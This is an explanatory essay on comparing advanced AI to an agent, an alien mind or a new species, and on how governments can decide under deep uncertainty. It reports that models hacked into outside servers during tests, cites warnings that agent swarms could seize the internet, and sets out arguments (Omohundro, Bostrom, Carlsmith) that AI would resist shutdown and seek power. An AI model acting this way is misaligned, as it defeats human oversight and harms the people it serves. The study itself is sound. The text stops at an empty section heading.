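# Advanced AI as an Agent, an Alien Mind or a New Species, and How to Plan Under Deep Uncertainty

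## The three comparisons and what deep uncertainty means

Advanced AI means artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, including systems that nobody has built yet. Such systems have no close precedent, so people who argue about them tend to compare them to something better known. Three comparisons are common: a powerful agent, an alien mind and a new species. Governments have to plan for this technology while its nature, dangers and benefits are all in dispute. Policy analysts call this condition deep uncertainty, and over the past few decades they have developed methods for making decisions under it.

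In an invented case, a government must decide what to do about the next generation of AI systems, which developers in its country are about to train. It has three options. Under "proceed", developers train and release the systems under existing law. Under "allow on conditions", they may go ahead only once they meet requirements that the government sets, such as an outside audit. Under "halt", nobody in the country may train the systems until the government lifts the order. The government's advisers disagree about what to do, as people do in real debates, largely because they disagree about what kind of thing these systems are. One adviser asks what goals the systems will pursue. Another points out how little anyone understands about how they think, and a third brings up what happened to other animals once humans arrived. A fourth suspects that the other three have been influenced by films,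 and wants to discuss product safety.

### The comparisons and their rivals

An agent is a system that chooses actions based on the results it expects. Comparing AI to an agent therefore means looking at its goals and what it might do to reach them. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, reasons this way in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026). He says that a system pursuing whatever goal people give it "may derive subgoals" that involve getting rid of people, even if nobody meant any harm.

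Comparing AI to an alien mind emphasises that its thinking may be unfamiliar and opaque. Such a mind could be very capable yet work in ways people cannot follow, so they could infer less from its good behaviour in one setting than they could from a person's. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, used the comparison as the title of an essay that describes AI as "grown more than designed" (*An Alien Mind*, 2026).

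Calling AI a new species shifts attention to power and competition. Humans control the world more than any other animal does because of their intelligence, and a more intelligent newcomer might take over that control. Richard Ngo named this the "second species" argument in *AGI safety from first principles*.

People can use more than one of these comparisons. Hinton spoke of goals and subgoals in September 2026 and of "alien beings" in October, and Ngo's species argument includes agents with goals. Each comparison mainly leads people to ask different questions.

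The oldest rival view is that AI is a tool. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, whose chips power much of the AI industry, and gave an interview in September 2026 that 董 summarises in *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*. According to that summary, Huang holds that AI is software to which people have given an objective, that it has no will of its own, and that engineers can make it safe by isolating and testing it. He said Nvidia puts 80% of its research and development resources into verification, which means checking that a chip does what it should. He estimates that AI laboratories put about 80% into capability and 20% into safety evaluation, and thinks they should gradually reverse the ratio.

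Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer another rival view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species" and group it with electricity and the internet. The word "normal" misleads some readers, so a few months later they explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that it does not mean mundane or predictable, and that a normal technology can still transform a society.

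The linguist Emily Bender would object to the advisers' use of the term "AI". In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) she argues that it has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. It covers systems that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, match photographs of faces and generate text, and she regards grouping them together as marketing. Her objection has some force because the government could easily write a rule for "AI" that accidentally covers a protein model. It has less force once the government specifies which systems it means, and here it can specify the next generation of general-purpose models, which do many kinds of intellectual work.

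It would be convenient if each view of AI came with its own option, tools with "proceed" and aliens with "halt". They do not line up like that. Huang's advice to a laboratory that cannot control its model is not to ship it, and he supports auditors, as Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*, reports. Pachocki wants mandatory safety bars for continued development, which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Both men could end up recommending "allow on conditions". They would probably quarrel over the conditions, since Huang thinks engineers already know how to establish control and Pachocki thinks that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. (Alignment here means getting an AI system to try to do the right thing by human standards.)

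### From Butler's letter to the autumn of 2026

The species comparison is older than the computer. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, sent a letter to *The Press* of Christchurch under the name Cellarius. The letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, appeared less than four years after *On the Origin of Species* and applied Darwin's idea to levers, clocks and steam engines. Butler argued that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants, that their usefulness to people played the role of natural selection, and that humans were creating their own successors. He predicted that people would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

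It is hard to tell how far Butler was joking, but he did consider what might hold the process back. He thought the interests of people and machines were inseparable for as long as machines needed people to build and repair them. That would change once machines could reproduce without help, and he noted that people were already using machinery to make machinery. He also proposed that people destroy every machine at once, a more drastic policy than any before the government in the running case. If they found that they could not, he argued, that would prove they had left it too late.

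Alan Turing, who had helped design some of the first electronic computers, took up the idea in 1951. He reasoned that thinking machines would soon surpass human abilities because they would not die and could improve by talking to one another. He said people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, and cited *Erewhon*, the novel in which Butler had reworked his letter, as an illustration. Less than a decade later, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that intelligent machines would pursue objectives of their own and that humans would be unable to stop them, a view close to today's agent comparison.

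Turing and Wiener had no machine of this kind to examine, but the people who issued warnings in the autumn of 2026 had one, or at least its immediate forerunners. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that three of its models hacked into three other organisations during tests. Some observers pointed out that people had switched off certain guardrails in both cases, so the incidents are weaker evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use than the headlines suggested. On 6 September Pachocki published his essay. He expects the next systems increasingly to drive their own development, and at roughly that point Butler's reassurance no longer holds. Within a week Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. He said that unless companies spent more time on safeguards, AI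 agents acting as a swarm could be capable of seizing the internet within six to twelve months. The Associated Press report *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (ABC News, 2026) describes these events and traces the warnings back to Turing and Wiener.

Hinton briefed US senators on 16 September. On 13 October he told the *Guardian* that "we're creating alien beings" and that people had only a couple of years to adapt. The same day, he and about 400 other scientists asked for an international body to set containment standards for AI models capable of hacking and to record containment failures (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). Huang had already dismissed fears of an existential threat as a "distraction" (Ruberry, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*).

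The government has a reason to listen to these comparisons now that people who build AI use them, but not a reason to defer to those people. Pachocki and Amodei see systems that outsiders cannot. However, they also hold senior posts at competing companies that new rules would affect, and Huang's company sells AI chips. Knowing how to train a model also does not make someone an expert on how armies, hospitals or stock markets will react to it.

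### Risk, Knightian uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty, which mean much the same in everyday speech. A person faces risk when the possible outcomes have known probabilities, as they do for an insurer with decades of records on house fires. When no reliable probabilities exist, the person faces uncertainty, which later writers call Knightian uncertainty.

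Under risk, the government's choice would come down to arithmetic. Suppose, with made-up quantities, that proceeding brings a benefit *B* if all goes well and a loss *L* if it ends in catastrophe, that the probability of catastrophe is *p*, and that halting counts as zero. On average, proceeding then does better than halting when

(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *L*, which is the same as *p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*).

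If the loss would be nineteen times as large as the benefit, the cut-off is 1 in 20, or 5%. The government proceeds if *p*, the probability of the loss, is below 5% and halts if it is above. Under Knightian uncertainty, the government cannot assign a value to *p*, but the rest of the formula is unchanged.

Deep uncertainty can remove the rest as well. The standard definition comes from three analysts at RAND, an American policy research organisation. For Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, it exists where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of three things:

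- the right conceptual model, that is, how the main forces that shape the future relate to one another;
- the probability distributions for the key variables in that model;
- how to value the possible outcomes.

In the RAND definition, the words "cannot agree" matter as much as "do not know". Every adviser may feel sure of the answer, but the government still faces deep uncertainty if their answers differ and it has no accepted way to choose between them. The definition therefore covers groups that have to act together, as well as the single decision-maker whose ability to calculate is the subject of Knight's distinction.

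RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* calls relying on the best available forecast "predict-then-act" and warns that it leads to overconfidence and to plans that fail when something unexpected happens. The railway tunnel under the English Channel is an example. Most of the forecasters who estimated its passenger numbers left out competition from low-cost airlines and the price cuts that ferry companies would make in response. Twenty years after it opened in 1994, the tunnel still did not carry the traffic they had predicted. More careful probabilities would not have helped much, because the airlines were not in the model. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that under deep uncertainty, advice based on predictions can also undermine trust in the experts who give it.

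### Why advanced AI meets all three parts

Pachocki expects the current pace of progress to continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better AI systems. On that view, capability is the main thing to watch. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also call advanced AI transformative, but they hold that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society changes. They sort people by whether they take AI's transformative potential seriously and whether they take these bottlenecks seriously. They call those who accept the potential but dismiss the bottlenecks technological determinists, and they count many heads of AI companies among them. A government that agreed with Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan would put more effort into resilience, so that institutions can absorb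 failures, and would treat alignment as only one defence among several.

The models also differ on what a halt would do. The formula above gave halting a value of zero, as if it had no effect. But Pachocki thinks the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them as a defence against other AI. A halt could leave the country without that defence if developers abroad carry on, or lower the danger everywhere if they follow its example. The government cannot work out from *p* which of these would happen. Some of the uncertainty also comes from gaps in the science. Pachocki says that large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them, and that his field has no satisfactory theory of how a model's behaviour will carry over to new situations.

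Hinton estimates a 10% to 20% chance that AI will cause human extinction within the next few decades. Huang calls that figure "not grounded on science". According to Constantin, Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. But bus companies can estimate that chance from crash records, and there is no comparable record of encounters with machines more intelligent than people. Hinton's estimate also covers all AI over decades, whereas the government needs an estimate for a single generation of systems under each of its three options. An adviser who applied the 10% figure to this decision would recommend a halt, because it exceeds the 5% cut-off. One who believed the risk was 1% would recommend going ahead, and the government has no data to settle their disagreement.

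Some people will reply that one can always name a probability and that refusing to do so is evasive. Climate researchers have argued about this for years. Some say the science cannot support reliable probabilities for future emissions, while others say that if experts don't give probabilities, less informed people will supply worse ones. The second group has a point, and the government may well want to hear its advisers' estimates, but it cannot treat any one of them as the agreed figure.

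The remaining disagreement is about how to value the outcomes. If the adviser's estimate stays at 1% but a minister who gives great weight to future generations puts the loss at 199 times the benefit, the cut-off drops to 0.5% and the same 1% now favours a halt. Another minister, who thinks mostly of patients whom AI-designed therapies might save, puts the loss at only three times the benefit. The cut-off then rises to 25%, and even Hinton's upper figure would not justify a halt. Better measurement of AI will not reconcile the two ministers. People can also disagree about values when no catastrophe is involved. In his letter, Butler describes machines keeping humans as people keep horses, and supposes that the humans would probably be better off than before. Pachocki wants humans to remain in control of the future. Two people could agree that Butler's future was coming and still disagree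 about whether it would be a success.

A government in this position can still work methodically. It first finds the comparison behind each adviser's argument and tests that comparison against what people know about actual AI systems. Next it lists the outcomes that the comparisons suggest or hide, and reduces them to a few futures, meaning possible courses of events against which it can judge a plan. Four are enough for the running case. It then chooses a rule that can rank "proceed", "allow on conditions" and "halt" without agreed probabilities. It stress-tests the top-ranked option, and RAND's Robust Decision Making is the best-known method for this. Finally, it decides when the benefits of waiting for more evidence outweigh the drawbacks, and when to restrict AI before anyone has proved harm.

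## Find the comparison behind an argument and take it apart

Advisers rarely say that they are arguing from a comparison. One tells the minister that the next AI systems "must not get out of the laboratory". Another says that developers should test them like any other product before they go on sale. The first is comparing AI to dangerous germs and the second to consumer goods, and each has adopted the policy normally applied to those things. The government needs to identify the comparison and then check whether it supports the advice.

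### How a comparison becomes a policy

*AI is Like…*, a review by Matthijs Maas for the Institute for Law & AI, collects 55 analogies for AI. It sorts them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what people use it for, or what side effects it has. "Alien" comes under what AI is, "agent" under how it works and "tool" under how people relate to it. "New species" is not on the list, though "next evolutionary stage or successor" comes close. The sorting helps because advisers who seem to contradict each other may be answering different questions, since an AI could be an alien mind and still serve people as a tool.

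Maas finds that metaphors affect five stages of a society's response to a technology. They affect what people invent. In the early 2000s, describing the electric car as a "computer on wheels" helped to keep engineers and investors interested after General Motors cancelled its own model. Metaphors also affect which scholars study a technology. Lawyers began to study software because they saw code as a kind of legal text. Metaphors affect what reaches the political agenda too. Campaigners won bans on blinding lasers and landmines partly by emphasising the injuries, an approach that has worked less well against "killer robots". When officials draft a policy, a comparison can determine which problems they look for. Early debates on nanotechnology relied heavily on comparisons with asbestos and genetically modified crops.

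The last stage is legislation and the courts. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called the generators collage tools that store compressed copies of other people's pictures. Some critics of the lawsuits replied that they were more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. If that comparison is right, copyright law either does not cover the training or permits it.

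In the running case, the adviser who thinks of AI as a product could leave a serious gap in the policy the government is drafting. Maas warns that product safety rules can miss risks that arise while a system is still in development, and the developers in this case have not yet begun training. The adviser will propose tests before release and may never ask whether the training run itself needs conditions.

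The word "cyberspace" shows how a metaphor can affect policy. For over a decade the US military treated the internet as a space, another domain of conflict like land, sea, air and outer space. Others called it an "information superhighway", which suggests public infrastructure under federal regulation. Armed forces have commands for the domains they fight in, and Maas holds that the "cyberspace" framing expanded the military's role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. He adds that it influenced how international law came to apply to cyber operations. The metaphor cannot explain all of this, because foreign hackers were a real problem and the country would have needed some organisation to deal with them whatever it called the internet, but it may help to explain why so much of the work went to the military.

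The comparison a court accepts could determine who is liable for a chatbot's mistakes. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for what their users post. If judges compare a chatbot to a search engine, its maker may receive some of that protection, but if they decide that the chatbot creates its own content, the maker may be liable for every falsehood.

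Metaphors are hard to avoid altogether, because even a dry definition can contain a comparison. Maas cites research by Krafft and colleagues, who found that AI researchers tend to define AI by its technical functions, while policymakers more often define it by human-like performance. They suggest that the policymakers' approach may direct attention towards future threats. Many governments and laboratories likewise compare AI with people when they define advanced AI as systems that match or exceed them.

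Instead of looking for the correct metaphor, Maas therefore proposes questions to ask about any discussion of AI: which metaphors people are using, which features these bring forward or hide, which others would fit, and what each would mean for regulation. The sentence about the laboratory is a useful example. Taken literally, it means only that developers should cut the systems off from the internet during tests and stop thieves from copying them. Comparing the systems to germs adds that a single escape is irreversible and that whatever escapes will multiply without help. It also hides that hospitals and companies are waiting for the AI, whereas nobody outside a laboratory wants the germ. The adviser may be able to defend both of the added ideas, but only with evidence about AI.

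### Do metaphors change what people decide?

A historian can show that a metaphor came before a policy but will struggle to show that it caused the policy. Psychologists can test for a causal effect more directly by giving people texts that differ only in their metaphors. Their best-known experiments of this kind are about crime.

In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students in California a paragraph about rising crime in Addison, an invented city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and the other half read that it was a virus infecting the city. Both groups saw the same crime figures. When asked what Addison should do, 74% of the answers from the "beast" group favoured enforcement, such as more police or harsher penalties, against 56% from the "virus" group. The remaining answers favoured reforms such as better schools. Only 15 students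 said the metaphor was the part of the text that had influenced them most, while the great majority named the statistics.

Four further online experiments explored how this worked. A single word was enough to change people's answers. When the texts differed only in whether the opening sentence called crime a "beast" or a "virus", the figures were 71% and 54%. But the word had to describe crime. People who thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a text without either metaphor gave almost identical answers, 64% and 65%. The metaphor also affected what people wanted to find out. When they were given four topics to investigate, 40% of the "beast" group chose police or prisons, compared with 22% of the "virus" group. That difference disappeared when the metaphor came at the end of the text, which suggests that people use an early metaphor to interpret what they read next.

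Because ministers usually choose from a list of options, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, had 939 people rank four or five measures against crime. An enforcement measure was the first choice of 42% of those who had read crime described as a "beast" and 31% of those who had read it described as a "virus". More than half of the people asked could not recall the metaphor afterwards, and their choices matched it as often as those of people who could.

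Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) later failed to find the effect in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* They pointed out that the original experiments had no neutral version, so nobody could tell which metaphor was influencing people or by how much. They added a version that called crime a "problem", and others that left out phrases such as "regain its strength", which might have reinforced the metaphor through the rest of the text. Across four experiments, one in Dutch and three in English, neither the metaphors nor the supporting phrases made a detectable difference. The first three experiments were too small to detect a small effect, so the team ran the last with 1,026 people and again found no effect. In the two experiments that measured opinions before and after, reading about crime made people more favourable to enforcement, whichever version they read.

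Thibodeau and Boroditsky, who ran the original study, replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015). Their reply depended on how to classify one of the five measures, neighbourhood watch programmes. In 2011, people rated these programmes 59 on a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), but in 2014 a new group rated them 37. Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore reclassified the measure as reform and pooled part of the Dutch team's largest experiment with a new one of their own. They found a small effect, with 34.0% of the "beast" readers choosing enforcement compared with 29.6% of the "virus" readers. Under the old classification, the same data showed a difference in the opposite direction. They also ran a test without the disputed measure, in which people chose between street patrols and education reform, and found a gap of about eight percentage points.

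| Experiment | People analysed | Chose enforcement after "beast" | Chose enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, several metaphorical phrases, own proposals | 455 | 74% | 56% |
| 2011, one metaphorical word, own proposals | 246 | 71% | 54% |
| 2013, ranking four or five measures | 939 | 42% | 31% |
| 2014, Dutch team's largest experiment | 697 | 53% | 55% |
| 2015, pooled data with new classification | 876 | 34% | 30% |
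| 2015, choice between two measures | 521 | 61% | 53% |

A German study did not settle the dispute. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, repeated the first experiment of 2011 and analysed the answers of 115 people, nearly all of them students. They report a successful replication, but the effect appears only if one leaves out the participants, about a quarter of the total, who proposed enforcement and reform equally. Even then, it passes the usual threshold for statistical significance only in a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect only in the expected direction. When they counted the mixed answers as the original study had, the difference was no longer significant.

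The most defensible reading is that a metaphor can nudge people's views on crime, usually in the expected direction, but by much less than the first experiments suggested. The effect is fragile, since it changes sign when researchers reclassify one of the five answers. The 2011 paper's most striking claim, that the choice of metaphor made more difference than party, has held up worst. That paper reported gaps of 18 to 22 points for metaphor and 8 or 9 for party or gender. In the two-measure test of 2015, metaphor accounted for about 8 points, while the gap between parties was 22 points, with 71% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats choosing enforcement.

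### Experiments on how people describe AI

The evidence so far gives limited support to the idea that wording matters more for AI than for crime. One might expect it to, because crime is familiar and most people already have opinions on it, while fewer have settled views on AI.

In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025), 122 students at the University of South Carolina read about "Dr. A.I.", a fictional system whose bad medical advice put several people in hospital and killed one. One version presented the system as an agent that "made an error" when it recommended a dangerous cure. The other presented it as an instrument, built by a company, that had generated the recommendation. On a scale from 1 to 100, the students gave the system nearly the same responsibility on average in both versions, 49.9 and 49.1. But students with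 little experience of AI blamed the system more when the text presented it as an agent, while those with more experience did not.

The experiment also measured blame for the company, which matters more to a government writing liability rules. The agent wording reduced this blame in the statistical model, but the plain average was slightly higher for the agent version (72) than for the instrument version (69), so a legislator should not rely much on this result. The finding about experience is more useful as a warning, because most of the students rated their own experience as very low and many ministers would have to give themselves a similar rating.

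A larger experiment found even less effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave Americans seven or eight pages of articles explaining either language models or recommendation systems. Each article had two versions with the same content. Where one version said that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", the other said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, people answered questions about who is responsible for harm, whether humans might lose control of AI, whether AI will replace workers, how much safety testing can achieve and whether AI is good for society. The analysis covered 815 people and used a method that can provide evidence that an effect is absent, as well as evidence that it is present. It indicated that human-like wording had little or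 no immediate effect on these views.

A separate group of participants did change their views substantially after reading articles that warned of catastrophe. They also began to describe AI in more human terms. Hou and colleagues leave open whether wording has more influence when people encounter it daily, as they do in the news.

Explicit warnings also had an effect in three experiments with 10,800 people, most in the United States and the rest in Britain. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed people headlines about existential risk, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits. A control group saw none. The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern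 about immediate harms, which people continued to consider more likely than catastrophe. This partly answers a common criticism, that such warnings distract the public from harm AI is already doing. But the experiments measured only people's concern, and because government staff are limited, the warnings could still draw them away from work on immediate harms.

None of these experiments compared "alien" or "species" with a plainer word, so anyone who claims those terms distort public debate, or do no harm, is extrapolating. Extrapolating is also difficult because Hou and colleagues changed only the wording of their articles, not the content, whereas a person who calls AI a new species is usually making a claim about danger as well. In that respect, the species comparison resembles the warnings that did change people's minds.

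It is also uncertain how many people think in these terms. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked a representative sample of Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works and collected nearly 12,000 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024. They sorted most of them into 20 groups. The two largest groups compared AI to a tool and a brain (about 10% each), followed by a search engine (9%). About 2% named some form of life, such as a plant, and another 2% an animal. None of the 20 groups was about aliens or a rival species. People increasingly compared AI to friends, teachers and assistants over that period, and less often to computers. The answers are more than two years old, and people who followed the warnings of autumn 2026 might reply differently.

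Cheng and colleagues also found that people who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who compared it to a thief tended to trust it less. This does not show that the metaphors affected trust, because someone who already distrusts AI companies may well compare AI to a thief.

An adviser's striking word is unlikely to overturn a minister's convictions, but a small influence matters when a cabinet is evenly split, and people seldom notice it. The crime studies suggest an easy precaution. In 2013 Thibodeau and Boroditsky told one group that two officials were arguing, one calling crime a beast and the other a virus, and asked which measure each would support. Most people could easily tell. An official preparing a briefing could likewise set two rival comparisons side by side, so that ministers can see which measures each one suggests. Nobody has tested whether this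 removes the metaphors' influence, but it at least makes the metaphors explicit.

### A test for an analogy

To judge whether a comparison is good, and not only whether it might sway people, the government can use a test from the philosophy of science. The British philosopher Mary Hesse set out the main idea in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963). She divided the features of the familiar thing into those the new thing shares, those it lacks, and those nobody is sure about yet. One of her examples compares gas molecules to billiard balls. Molecules move and collide as billiard balls do, but they have no colour. The features in doubt are the interesting ones because they give scientists something to investigate.

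An argument by analogy usually takes this form: a familiar case has certain features, *F*, and a certain result, *R*; a new case also has *F*; so the new case will probably have *R* too. The conclusion follows only if *F* helps to bring about *R*. If one car has broken down, an engine fault it shares with a second car is a reason to expect the second to break down too, but having the same colour, seats and radio is not.

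Hesse therefore required a causal link between the shared features and the result. The philosopher Paul Bartha developed this requirement in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010). He asks whoever makes the argument to explain how the features and the result are connected in the familiar case. There must then be some reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, and no known difference that would break it.

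Suppose one of the advisers says, "AI is like a tiger cub." One American in the survey by Cheng and colleagues similarly called AI a tame wolf. The adviser means that a system that is harmless and appealing today will become dangerous to its owners as it develops. Here *R* is the danger, and the adviser has to show that AI shares the features that make a grown tiger dangerous.

| Feature of the tiger cub | Does AI share it? | Does it help to make the grown tiger dangerous? |
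|---|---|---|
| It is appealing now | Yes, many people like using AI | No |
| It will become much stronger | Yes, if developers keep training more capable systems | Yes |
| It has inherited a drive to hunt | Unknown: training might or might not produce goals that conflict with people's | Yes |
| It grows whether or not its owner wants it to | Not so far: developers decide to train each new generation | Yes, because the owner cannot keep it at a safe size |
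| Its owner cannot rewrite its instincts | Partly: developers can retrain a system but cannot be sure of the result | Yes |

The cub's appeal makes the comparison charming but is irrelevant to the argument. Its growing strength is relevant, but strength alone does not make an animal a threat to its owner, as carthorses show. Most of the danger comes from combining strength with the drive to hunt, which tigers have because their ancestors lived by killing. AI systems have no such ancestors. The advisers disagree about whether training gives these systems anything that would have the same effect as that drive, and facts about tigers cannot settle the question.

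A puppy, like a tiger cub, is small and appealing and will grow stronger, but most puppies grow into animals that live safely with people, because people bred their ancestors for it over thousands of years. The two animals differ in how they came by their drives. The useful question for the government is therefore whether training resembles dog breeding, in which people selected for the character they wanted, or leaves behind drives that nobody chose. Developers do select for good behaviour, but they select on the behaviour they can see, which may not carry over to new situations.

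The fourth row matters for the choice between the three options. An owner cannot stop a healthy cub from growing, so the only safe course is not to keep one. A government can stop developers from training a larger system, or let them train it in steps and examine the result of each. Someone thinking of tigers may overlook training in steps and choose "halt". This difference could shrink, however, if the recursive self-improvement that Pachocki expects makes it harder for people to control whether AI systems grow.

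After the test, the adviser's sentence might read, "If training gives the next systems goals that conflict with ours, they will be harder to control the more capable they become, and we cannot yet tell whether training does this." This version is longer and less memorable, but it shows the government what it would need to find out, and it no longer points to one option. It would support "allow on conditions" if tests could reveal such goals in time, and "halt" if they could not.

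Reassuring comparisons need the same treatment. Huang holds up chip-making as a model for AI safety because his company, Nvidia, spends so much on verification. Verification works for chips because engineers start with a specification, a precise statement of what the chip should do, and check the design against it. His argument therefore depends on whether AI systems can be specified in the same way, not on the size of the budget. Developers can specify some things about an AI system, for instance that it must not open certain files, but nobody has written a specification for good judgement across most intellectual work. If nobody can, spending as much as Nvidia does would not bring the same assurance. The comparison holds for the parts of a system that engineers can specify, and the government could reasonably require chip-like verification for those.

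### The case against analogies

Some people would rather avoid such comparisons. In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (2024), Matthew Barnett, who writes on AI forecasting, accepts that an analogy can help explain an idea, but he objects that people constantly mistake analogies for arguments and often intend them as arguments. He says this gives the impression that someone has a specific and credible model of how AI will behave when nobody does. The tiger cub analogy supports his point. It seems informative because people know a great deal about tigers, but none of that knowledge is about AI.

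Barnett's criticism is strongest when people choose a comparison to fit a conclusion they have already reached. An adviser can always find an animal that fits their view of AI, such as a tiger if they fear it or a puppy if they welcome it. If the government lets advisers argue this way, the more vivid speaker will win. Adding more analogies on the same side does not help, because ten comparisons that all assume hostile goals provide no more evidence of hostile goals than one does.

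Defenders of analogies reply that the lack of a credible model is the reason for using them. Researchers who have no theory of their subject still need a source of hypotheses, and a better-understood case is often the best one. Hesse herself defended analogies on these grounds. She thought scientists needed them to extend a theory to new phenomena, even after the theory was complete. Thibodeau and Boroditsky, whose experiments might seem to count against metaphors, note in their 2013 paper that a new metaphor can suggest new solutions to an old problem and allow more people to take part in a debate about policy. For example, comparing AI to a tiger cub can help a minister who has never trained a model ask sensible questions about it.

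The defenders can also point out that people who give up analogies in public may go on using them in private. Maas thinks analogies may be hard to avoid, and his view is supported by the fact that even supposedly neutral definitions have framing effects. If an adviser states a comparison openly, others can at least challenge it.

An analogy doesn't have to pass the whole test to refute a claim that something always or never happens. A single counterexample is enough, however little it resembles AI in other ways. For example, dog breeding refutes the claim that people always understand what they produce, since breeders changed the character of dogs for thousands of years without knowing that genes existed. This removes a bad reason for confidence, but it doesn't prove anything about how AI will behave.

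Barnett and his critics disagree less than they appear to, because they are talking about different stages of the government's work. His critics are right that many comparisons are useful early in an inquiry, when the government wants to know what might happen, but Barnett is right that a comparison nobody has examined should not decide the final choice between "allow on conditions" and "halt". The government can respect both views by letting advisers bring any comparison they like, as long as each adviser also writes down what the comparison predicts, what would cause that in an AI system, and what evidence would show the prediction to be wrong. The adviser with the tiger cub, for example, would need to look for signs that AI systems pursue goals of their own.

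## Check how far AI systems are agents

Signs of goals are easy to find because people describe almost any complicated machine as if it had goals. A chess player will say that a program wants to win a pawn, and this description helps the player guess its next move. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. As he explained in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), someone who adopts it treats the thing as rational, works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and expects it to do whatever serves those wants.

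An adviser who calls the next AI systems agents could mean only that this description predicts what the systems will do, or could be making the stronger claim that they plan towards lasting goals of their own. A chess program fits the first claim very well because it reliably defends its queen, but it doesn't fit the second at all, since it does nothing to stop its owner from closing the program.

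Dennett might have resisted this contrast, since he thought that having beliefs and desires just means being reliably predictable in this way. The government doesn't need to settle that dispute, because the two claims lead to different predictions. If only the modest claim is true, a system's apparent goal should change whenever people change its task, whereas if the ambitious claim is true, the same goal should keep appearing in unrelated tasks, even against instructions. Wording can make this difference harder to see, as it did for the inexperienced students who blamed "Dr. A.I." more when the text presented it as an agent.

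### Five parts of agency

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) focuses on systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world. They also have what he calls strategic awareness, which means their model is accurate enough to represent what they would gain from having power over people.

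In *AGI safety from first principles*, Richard Ngo divides agency more finely, into six traits that a system can have to different degrees: self-awareness, planning, choosing plans by their consequences, caring about large-scale effects, internal coherence and flexibility. In a podcast interview with Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, he also linked general intelligence to acting coherently over days, weeks or months. He argued that a system can memorise enough tricks for a short, narrow task, but that a long one requires more than that.

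For the government's purposes, the two accounts reduce to five questions that testers can investigate separately:

- Planning: does the system compare possible actions by their likely results before it acts?
- Awareness of its situation: does it register that it is an AI, whether it is in a test and what people could do to it?
- Length of task: how long a job can it complete without help?
- Stability of goals: does it pursue the same end when the wording, the session or the setting changes?
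- Scope of goals: how much of the world, and how much of the future, does it try to affect?

A system can have some parts of agency without the others. A thermostat has a stable goal but cannot plan. A chess program plans well, but only in chess.

### Why different goals might lead to the same behaviour

The best-known argument for fearing AI agents applies even to those with harmless goals. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a robot built to play chess would resist being turned off and try to acquire resources, unless its designers took special care. The robot can't win games while it is off, and more computing power would help it win more often. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the point in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), calling it instrumental convergence. He listed intermediate goals that would help with almost any final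 goal: staying in existence, keeping the final goal unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and gaining resources.

Carlsmith explains that agency would matter because an AI that sought power would work against the people trying to contain it, unlike nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread. The AI might also be better at planning than they are. He builds this into a six-step argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He put the probability that all six steps hold at about 5% in 2021 and raised it to more than 10% a year later.

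The argument requires several of the five parts at once. A system must be able to plan to work out that shutdown would interfere with its goal, and it needs information about its situation to recognize that someone might shut it down. The scope of its goal also matters, because a system whose goal ends with today's task has a reason to avoid shutdown today but not to build up power for next year.

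### What the power-seeking theorem proves

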